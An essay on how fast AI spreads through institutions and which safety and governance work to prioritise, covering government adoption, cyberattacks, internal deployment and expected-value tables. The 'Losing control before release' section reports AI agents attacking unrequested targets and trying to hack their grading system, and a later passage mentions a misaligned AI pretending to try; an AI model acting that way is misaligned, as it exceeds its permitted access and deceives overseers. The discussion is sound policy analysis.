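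The world was also lucky that the models found weaknesses in the older cryptographic methods, because a weakness in the new ones would have been much harder to deal with. NIST had prepared the new standards to resist attacks by quantum computers, but they also help here because they use different mathematics. NIST had partly hedged against a weakness in the new methods too. Two of its first three standards depend on mathematical structures called lattices, but the third, for signatures, does not, and in 2025 it chose a backup for encryption that doesn't use lattices either. A country that wants resilience has to fund such backups before it knows whether it will need them.

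### AI inside the American government

Agencies may also need AI to keep up with companies that use it. Vaintrob (2025) makes this case for the United States in *The AI Adoption Gap*, published by the research organisation Forethought. She argues that the federal government is falling behind the private sector in adopting AI and that the gap will probably widen. Private job listings were four times as likely as public ones to involve AI. By her account, the Department of Defense held 70 to 90% of federal AI contracts, which left little for the civilian agencies that would have to regulate the technology. She blames old computer systems, complicated purchasing, a shortage of technical staff, and careers in which officials gain little from trying something new and risk a lot if it fails.

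Vaintrob warns of two dangers. In the first, which she calls state capacity collapse, AI companies and their systems change so fast that the government can't keep track of what they do or enforce its laws. In the second, the government adopts AI slowly until a crisis or a new political priority makes it rush and skip testing. By then the systems will be more capable and more dangerous to install badly, and there may be fewer companies to buy them from.

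She offers little direct evidence that late adoption would be rushed. The American response to unemployment in 2020 is a partial precedent. States had to pay new benefits within weeks, many through decades-old computer systems, and at first applicants to one large programme could vouch for their own past earnings. The Government Accountability Office later estimated that fraud cost between $100 billion and $135 billion. The failure was in checking claims and had nothing to do with AI, but it shows what agencies may drop when they have to move fast.

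More recent figures complicate her account of a slow government. Makridis, in *AI Adoption Rapidly Growing in Public Sector*, reports Gallup's survey for the end of 2025, which covers all levels of government:

| | Public sector | Private sector |
|---|---|---|
| Use AI at work at least a few times a year | 43% | 41% |
| Use it several times a week or more | 21% | 25% |
| Say their organisation has a clear AI strategy | 37% | 53% |

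The near tie exists partly because the private sector includes more people in shops and factories, who use AI less. Finance is a better comparison for office-based agencies, and 40% of its employees used AI several times a week or more.

Federal agencies also reported more than 3,600 uses of AI in 2025, up 69% in a year, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026). Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) puts the rise at 105%, because it starts from a lower count for 2024. Even 69% overstates real growth. NASA went from 18 uses to 425, mainly because of a change in reporting, according to its spokeswoman in FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Without NASA, the rise is about 50%. The federal inventory leaves out the Defense Department and parts of the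 intelligence services. Nearly 60% of the listed uses with a known status were still at the pilot stage or earlier.

Expertise has not grown in the same way. Brookings found 318 federal job listings that asked for AI skills in 2024, but only 160 for full-time roles from the start of 2025 to early 2026. Many of the specialists hired in 2023 and 2024 were still on probation when the government began to cut its workforce, which made them easier to dismiss. Contractors helped build 72% of the AI systems now in full use for which agencies report the developer. An agency can therefore have thousands of staff who use a chatbot but hardly anyone able to test an AI system or question the company that sells it. Buying is also slow because budgeting begins a year and a half before the financial year, so an agency that wants to buy a tool in October 2027 had to start planning around April 2026.

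The safeguards look weaker still. Agencies are supposed to report how they test and monitor "high-impact" uses, such as those that decide who gets a benefit. They left out some of this information for more than 85% of the high-impact uses in operation in 2025. Agencies may have run tests without reporting them, and they had until April 2026 to meet the minimum practices or shut a system down. FedScoop reports that around that date several agencies added details to their lists, but some removed the "high-impact" label.

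Removing the high-impact label is fairly easy, since a use counts as high-impact only if the AI's output is the "principal basis" for a decision. An official who looks at an AI recommendation before signing can argue that the recommendation was not the principal basis. In August 2026 the government's personnel agency said that AI that supports the evaluation of job applicants probably falls outside the category, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026). The European Union treats such software as high-risk. The experiments with radiologists showed that people often follow a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. A test based on whether a person made the final decision will therefore miss some of the uses that matter most.

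Vaintrob's two dangers can also occur together. Rudolf Rojas, a security lead at the Department of Agriculture, told a conference in October 2026 that cuts to staff and contractors had made keeping a person in the loop "untenable" (Will 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). He wants AI agents to do the work and report back, with minimal privileges and constant monitoring of the networks they run on. An adviser at Customs and Border Protection told the same conference that he favoured human review. These are the views of two officials, but Rojas describes a department that has lost capacity and is adopting AI faster because of it.

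Critics of Vaintrob's analysis make the more basic objection that governments lack the will to regulate AI more than they lack the skill. A government that runs on a company's models may have even less will, because restricting the company would disrupt the government's own work. Vaintrob lists this among the risks and suggests separating the officials who buy AI from those who regulate it. Skill can't make up for a lack of will, but governments that have the will still need skill, as the Australian inbox and the badly designed steamboat law of 1838 show.

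AI can also make a government more capable without making it better. Part of the Department of Health and Human Services uses AI to find grants and job descriptions that conflict with the president's orders against diversity programmes. Whatever the merits of those orders, the software lets an administration check far more documents than its staff could read. Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *AI Use by the US Government Is Ballooning*, object that the public can learn so little about such uses.

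Vaintrob's most useful advice to governments is probably the part that applies however fast AI is adopted: hire people who can test AI systems, stay able to work without those systems, and arrange in advance for outside experts who could join an agency in an emergency. A government that did this would lose little even if it turned out not to need AI quickly.

### Reforming institutions without losing their protection

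Slow institutions cause harm as well as prevent it. On 10 November 2026, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan announced the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab (STABL), a research organisation to study which causes of delay are worth keeping. Kapoor and Narayanan had previously predicted that AI would spread slowly, in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) sort opinions by two questions: whether AI could transform society, and whether institutions will limit how fast it does. They say yes to both. They think many AI executives, and some of the industry's fiercest critics, say yes only to the first and expect superintelligence to remove the institutional obstacles. Others treat present institutions as fixed and try to make AI fit them. STABL's founders think institutions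 provide stability but need serious reform, and they want resilience to become central to managing AI's risks.

Tyler Cowen cites the wait for drug approval as a reason to expect slow progress. Kapoor and colleagues, whose main example is clinical trials, treat that wait as the problem to work on and ask what prevents faster testing, including by computer simulation.

The British RECOVERY trial, which began in March 2020, shows that reform can shorten a trial without weakening it. Doctors enrolled the first Covid patient nine days after the researchers drafted the protocol. They collected little data on each patient and compared several treatments with a single group that received the usual care. With 2,000 patients in each group, testing four treatments this way takes 10,000 patients, while four separate trials would take 16,000 because each would need its own comparison group. About a hundred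 days after it started, the trial showed that the cheap steroid dexamethasone cut deaths among patients on ventilators by about a third.

The method can't produce results this quickly for every disease. It was fast here partly because hospitals were full of patients and researchers counted deaths within 28 days. A drug meant to delay dementia by five years takes years to test, however well the trial is run, unless researchers find an early sign that reliably predicts the result. A simulation could replace part of a trial only after researchers had checked its predictions against real patients' outcomes, which would also take time.

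STABL has announced an agenda but no reforms yet. It will have difficulty telling a wasteful delay from a protective one. Thalidomide's makers, for example, thought Frances Kelsey's questions were a wasteful delay. One way to decide may be to test a quicker method against the old one, as the Swedish mammography trial did. The software company that let human review lapse made a similar change but had much less to compare it with. An institution that measures what its slow steps achieve can remove some of them safely, but few institutions measure this.

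### The two-paper limit

An overwhelmed institution can't wait for a study like that. arXiv, the server where researchers post papers before peer review, received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, roughly double the monthly number two years earlier. Its moderators were also seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope". From 1 October it limited each submitter to two papers a month. Its announcement, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, called the limit a stopgap in response to AI.

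Submissions rose again, to a record 42,152 in October, according to *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* in Times Higher Education, partly because October has an extra day. Submissions per day rose about 1%, from about 1,345 to 1,360, whereas doubling in two years means growth of about 3% a month. The cap may have slowed the growth, but one month of data isn't enough to tell, because researchers are busier at some times of year than others.

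There are also reasons to expect the cap to have a small effect. It doesn't restrict people who submit one or two thin papers a month, and four colleagues who take turns could still submit eight a month between them. It also delays honest researchers who finish three good papers at once.

arXiv could act quickly because it controls its own website and a limit on numbers needs no judgement about quality. The move to new encryption involves millions of organisations that have to change equipment they often don't control. A cap of this kind resembles the trading pauses that followed the Flash Crash, but trading could resume after five minutes, while arXiv's moderators will face the same flood next month. To lift the cap, arXiv would need more moderators or a reliable way to screen papers, and any screening tool would need testing on papers that people had already judged.

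## Which dangers do not wait for wide adoption, and what does that mean for priorities?

arXiv could wait until the papers arrived before limiting them, because a few months of thin papers do little lasting damage. Some dangers from AI leave no such room. A few criminals can attack a hospital that has never bought an AI tool, and a developer can lose control of a model it hasn't released. If the gravest harms come from so few people, rules and case law that take ten or twenty years to build may arrive after the events that mattered most.

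The main objection to timing safety work to slow diffusion is that some dangers arise before AI is widely adopted. The best evidence comes from computer security, where attacks that use AI rose sharply in the autumn of 2026.

### Attackers have no compliance departments

A bank that wants to use an AI agent has to satisfy its lawyers, security staff and perhaps a regulator, while a criminal needs only a computer and access to a model. In June 2026 the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI would transform both attack and defence, and that "the timeline is not years, it is months" (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). In early November, experts had still not seen attacks rise in line with the number of flaws AI was finding. Three weeks later, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*,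 from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September.

The attackers use "agentic offensive frameworks", software in which AI agents look for weaknesses in a network and exploit them. Its developers intended it for companies testing their own defences, but criminals combine it with cheap open models, or with commercial models they access through illegal resellers. Martin (2026) writes in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the best-known framework, Artex, was reportedly behind a breach at the European Commission in October. Laws that bind a handful of frontier developers do little to control an open model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

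The NCSC found that none of the weaknesses used in the attacks were new, and that the tools gave a typical attacker no new abilities. The tools also make so much noise on a network that defenders can easily detect them, at least for now. But they have made attacks faster and cheaper. An agent can find in minutes a forgotten key that might have gone unnoticed for years. The NCSC thinks ordinary good practice would prevent nearly everything it has seen.

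Japan has published the most detailed figures. Companies there must report personal data breaches within days, and the Personal Information Protection Commission's summary of recent trends, *最近の不正アクセスによる個人データの漏えい等の傾向*, counts the reports that involve unauthorised access.

| Period in 2026 | Reports | Reports a day |
|---|---|---|
| April | 166 | 5.5 |
| June | 185 | 6.2 |
| August | 235 | 7.6 |
| September | 303 | 10.1 |
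| 1–16 October | 830 | 51.9 |

Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) links many of these breaches to AI tools, though the official figures don't record how the attackers worked. The figures also probably overstate the rise in attacks, because a company and its contractor may both report the same event. *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026) reports that an attack on one service, KARTE, on 13 November led to breaches at about 2,200 companies. If each company filed a report, that attack produced more reports than Japan received from April to mid-October.

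Shared suppliers are a danger, much like monoculture in AI models. A private survey found that Japanese providers of cloud services for businesses had fewer than ten breaches a month until the summer, and 52 in November. A business that uses such a provider can lose its data even if it hasn't adopted any AI.

Slow diffusion makes this worse, because attackers adopt AI faster than the organisations they attack. The NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* warns that defenders can't use AI the way attackers do. One likely reason is that an attacker loses little if an agent crashes the machine it is probing, while a hospital can't risk a defensive agent taking its patient records offline by mistake. David Chismon, a technology chief at the agency, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term. The NCSC's *Cyber chief* predicts AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure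 within two years and blames years of "tech on the cheap".

This danger arrives early, but much of the work that reduces it is slow, because thousands of hospitals and water companies have to install updates, replace old equipment and test backups. Here the objection mainly changes the order of the work, because security has to come before the details of sector rules. Biological attacks are a harder case, since they too might need only a few users, and a vaccine takes far longer to develop and distribute than a software update.

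### AI that builds AI

AI companies use their most advanced systems internally before anyone else can, as *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) predicted. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with advanced hacking abilities. It was available inside the company for at least six weeks before the public heard of it.

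Most obstacles that slow diffusion are missing inside a developer. The users know the system, no agency has to approve it, and the company can reorganise its own research whenever it likes. Fortune (2026) reports that Claude writes more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase, and that engineers ship about eight times as much code per quarter as they did before 2025. Volume of code is a poor measure of progress, as the GitHub study showed, so Anthropic's research is probably not moving eight times as fast. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote in September that AI had advanced drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation. If he is right, frontier capability could change enormously while the Census figure for business adoption moves by a few points.

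Kapoor and colleagues are more doubtful. In their first tests, AI agents could not carry out open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers the agents produced. Amodei agrees that AI can't yet build its successor without people. They disagree about how long that will last, and outsiders have little evidence to judge by. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* notes that outside oversight of this work is limited and proposes that companies disclose what the models can do, how staff use them, what safeguards apply and who is in charge.

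In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposes laws that would give outside evaluators roughly the access an employee has, and Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators. He also wants a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company may use a much more capable model to improve later ones. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic is trying a 14-day version, which it may lengthen.

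In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, the forecaster Eli Lifland (2026) gives the AI Futures Project's estimates of how much time these waits would gain.

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

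These are medians from a very uncertain model, and the longer wait is assumed to start in January 2027 and to cover every small improvement. Even the largest delay, five months, is less than a third of the sixteen months by which the EU postponed its rules for hiring and credit software. An institution that needs that much extra time to finish a technical standard can't respond in time to a danger that develops in two months.

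### Losing control before release

The case that worries Amodei most is the break-in at Hugging Face. By his account, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets that were unrelated to their task and that nobody had asked them to attack. Some agents sacrificed themselves for the group, and the swarm tried to hack the system grading it. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could hijack computers across the whole internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. This is his personal judgement, with no published calculation behind it. His company, Anthropic, competes with OpenAI, though he says it has had similar, less severe incidents too.

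Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning nobody knows whether its true probability is above zero. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they argue that organisations will give an AI important decisions only after it has proved reliable in lesser ones. For example, they say a robot that stole paperclips because its owner wanted them quickly would never be given more responsible tasks.

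The Hugging Face break-in shows a gap in this argument, because OpenAI's agents took access that nobody had given them. A cautious customer could not have prevented the attack by withholding access. Narayanan and Kapoor also think the main defences against a misaligned AI are the same as those against criminals, such as secure infrastructure. This point holds up better, since a well-defended server is harder for any attacker to enter. But nobody knows whether such defences would work against an AI far more capable than any human attacker.

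Regulators have usually learned from accidents, but they may not get that chance with AI. On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander gives only even odds of a "warning shot" before AI passes what he calls the point of no return, after which people would have no plausible chance of stopping an AI that wanted to eliminate them. A warning shot would be a disaster or near-disaster that frightens people about AI as much as the attacks of September 2001 frightened them about terrorism. One reason he gives for doubting there will be one is that people may be slow to put AI in charge of dangerous systems. Slow diffusion would then prevent the medium-sized accidents that might have served as a warning, while capability kept growing in the laboratory.

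### Could AI do the governance work itself?

Another objection is that long programmes of human work will be wasted because AI will soon do them better. Alexander makes this argument about alignment, the problem of giving AI the goals its developers intend. An AI no cleverer than the best human researchers might be able to solve it, since a company could run millions of copies to do the equivalent of centuries of work. If such an AI arrives before a dangerous one, it could solve the problem for us. By the same reasoning, it could also draft device standards or audit banks.

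Alexander also warns that a misaligned AI might only pretend to try, and that alignment may be harder to train for than tasks with clear right answers. Lifland doubts that high confidence in the alignment of superintelligent AI is only a year or two away, even with AI speeding up the research.

Much of the work of governance isn't intellectual. An AI could write a monitoring plan for a dosing tool in a minute, but it would still need years of pooled hospital records to show that serious failures are rare. Legislators have to give an agency its powers, and the public has to accept the result. A regulator would also need an independent way to check an AI's audit of another AI. It therefore makes sense to start on records, legal powers and trained staff now, and to be more cautious about spending years on long guidance documents that an AI may soon be able to draft.

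### The most dangerous time for policy

Early choices may settle later outcomes. This seems to favour working on the frontier and leaving hospitals for later, but the policy writer Anton Leicht draws a different conclusion from it in *The Most Dangerous Time in AI Policy*. He expects a gap, probably of years, between the wide and disruptive deployment of human-level AI and superintelligence. During that gap, governments will make decisions that are hard to undo, such as whether to nationalise AI development or permit superintelligence at all. Voters and politicians will by then be ready for drastic measures, some prudent and some disastrous.

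Leicht thinks human-level AI could make good decisions harder. Mass unemployment among office workers could make politics so angry that careful policy has no chance. Countries without access to the best AI might fall behind, or attack a rival before it gets stronger. Legislators and officials who already struggle to understand technology companies would have to keep up with much faster changes.

Leicht compares the period to pouring the concrete for a dam, and cites the 1963 disaster at Vajont in Italy, which killed about 2,000 people. He describes the dam as collapsing, but it held. A landslide from the unstable mountainside fell into the reservoir and sent a wave over the top. The real event suits his argument better, because he wants people to work now on the conditions surrounding superintelligence policy: the labour market, wide international access to AI, and governments' ability to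 understand the technology. He would leave detailed policy on superintelligence until people know more about it.

The case for hiring people who can test a model, or for a standing committee that revises a code as the American electricians' did, holds even if rules written now will fit badly. Leicht thinks they will, and says that most specific proposals for superintelligence have already proved inapplicable. Narayanan and Kapoor likewise think AI's risks are too hard to identify before deployment for most rules made in advance to work.

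Leicht's argument depends on the order of events. On Alexander's estimates, superhuman AI would usually arrive while human-level AI was still spreading, so the calm work Leicht recommends might have very little time to take effect. But politics could turn volatile long before AI does half of all knowledge work. Losing a tenth of office jobs in two years would probably be enough to cause that volatility.

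His advice on access also conflicts with security. Open models would help poorer countries keep up, but the NCSC finds attackers using the same kind of model. Narayanan and Kapoor admit a similar conflict in their own position, because releasing models openly spreads power more widely if AI stays a normal technology but could let out something uncontrollable if it doesn't.

### Weighing the two kinds of work

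Suppose a programme, such as building up case law on AI medical advice, pays off ten years after AI can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. Alexander gives a 50% chance that AI will be doing half of those jobs by then. If the programme is worthless once that has happened, it has at most a 50% chance of being useful.

Some of that half is lost to early failure. Alexander gives a 50% chance that AI passes the point of no return within the same ten years. He gives a 20% chance that the first AIs to do so will want to eliminate humanity and, if they don't, a 30% chance that something else permanently limits what humanity can achieve. The chance of failure if AI passes that point is therefore 44% (0.20 + 0.80 × 0.30), and the chance of such a failure within ten years is 22% (0.50 × 0.44).

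The share of the programme's full value that a planner can expect is

S = (1 − F + hF) × (1 − q)

Here F is the chance that AI spreads widely before the programme is finished, h is the share of the programme's value that remains if that happens, and q is the chance that something makes the programme moot first. The formula treats these two events as independent.

| Assumptions | F | h | q | Share of value expected |
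|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pays off after 10 years, no early failure | 50% | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| Early failure included | 50% | 0 | 22% | 39% |
| Passing the point of no return always makes the programme moot | 50% | 0 | 50% | 25% |
| Early failure included, late rules keep half their value | 50% | 50% | 22% | 59% |
| Early failure included, pays off after 3 years | 25% | 0 | 11% | 67% |

On these numbers, a programme that produces something useful within three years is worth far more than one that delivers everything in year ten. The value of late rules, h, matters almost as much as the time to payoff. American car safety law came very late and still saved many lives, so zero is too low a value of h for most safety rules.

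The starting date matters even more. A programme that begins now and takes ten years will finish at the end of 2036, and Alexander gives only a 50% chance that AI able to do most knowledge work will exist by 2034. If we interpolate linearly between his dates and count early failure as before, such a programme keeps about 74% of its value. Most of that value comes from cases where that AI is late or has only just arrived.

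The independence assumption probably makes the results too low. Alexander thinks the point of no return will usually require wide diffusion or extremely capable AI, so early failure is less likely when diffusion is slow. His numbers give much less support to programmes that need thirty years. He gives no 75% figure for the diffusion gap because he expects other changes to have made the idea of diffusion obsolete by then.

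None of this shows which work is worth more. Suppose the ten-year programme on medical advice would save 100,000 lives if it kept its full value, but keeps 39% on average and so saves 39,000. An equally expensive programme at the frontier would match it by lowering the chance of a catastrophe that kills 8 billion people by about 1 in 200,000. Alexander thinks a really good alignment team, with years to work and plenty of computing power, would lower the chance of doom by 20 percentage points compared with a mediocre one. No funder can tell whether the frontier programme would supply a ten-thousandth of that difference, which would make it worth about four times as much as the medical programme, or a hundred-thousandth, which would make it worth less than half as much.

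Narayanan and Kapoor reject such calculations for this reason. They point out that AI risk has no useful record of similar events and no precise model, and that forecasters' estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. They're right that the arithmetic can't show which option is best, but it can still show that a programme should deliver something early, whatever the chance of catastrophe.

People are also harder to move between the two kinds of work than money is. An FDA reviewer who knows how to judge a sepsis tool can't easily become an alignment researcher, and switching would waste that expertise. The choice is mainly open to funders with uncommitted money and people early in their careers.

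Many tasks do not require this choice. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend "no regret" policies that help whatever AI turns out to be, including early warning systems, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and more technical expertise in government. The table sorts these and other tasks by how they would fare if capable AI spread within a few years or over decades.

| Task | If AI spreads fast | If AI spreads slowly | Useful in both? |
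|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting, including near misses | Warns other users and developers within days | Builds the records that sector rules need | Yes |
| Secure infrastructure: updates, backups, new encryption | Protects against attacks already under way | Protects old equipment that stays in use for years | Yes |
| Government staff who can test AI | Gives agencies someone to call in a crisis | Improves purchasing and regulation for decades | Yes |
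| Whistleblower protection | May be the only early news from inside a developer | Exposes faults that audits miss | Yes |
| Simple limits, such as caps on doses or lending | Work before anyone understands the failure | Hold until better rules are ready | Yes, where stopping is safe |
| Outside evaluators inside developers | Can see dangers before release | Make safety claims easier to check | Yes, but most valuable if fast |
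| Waiting periods before new models do AI research | Gain weeks or months when time is scarcest | Cost some progress for less benefit | Mainly if fast |
| Detailed standards for a single use | May be out of date when finished | Repay the years they take | Mainly if slow |
| Case law on reasonable care | Comes after most organisations have adopted AI | Guides the many that haven't | Mainly if slow |
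| Open release of the most capable models | Arms attackers before defenders are ready | Spreads benefits and limits concentration of power | No, the two cases conflict |
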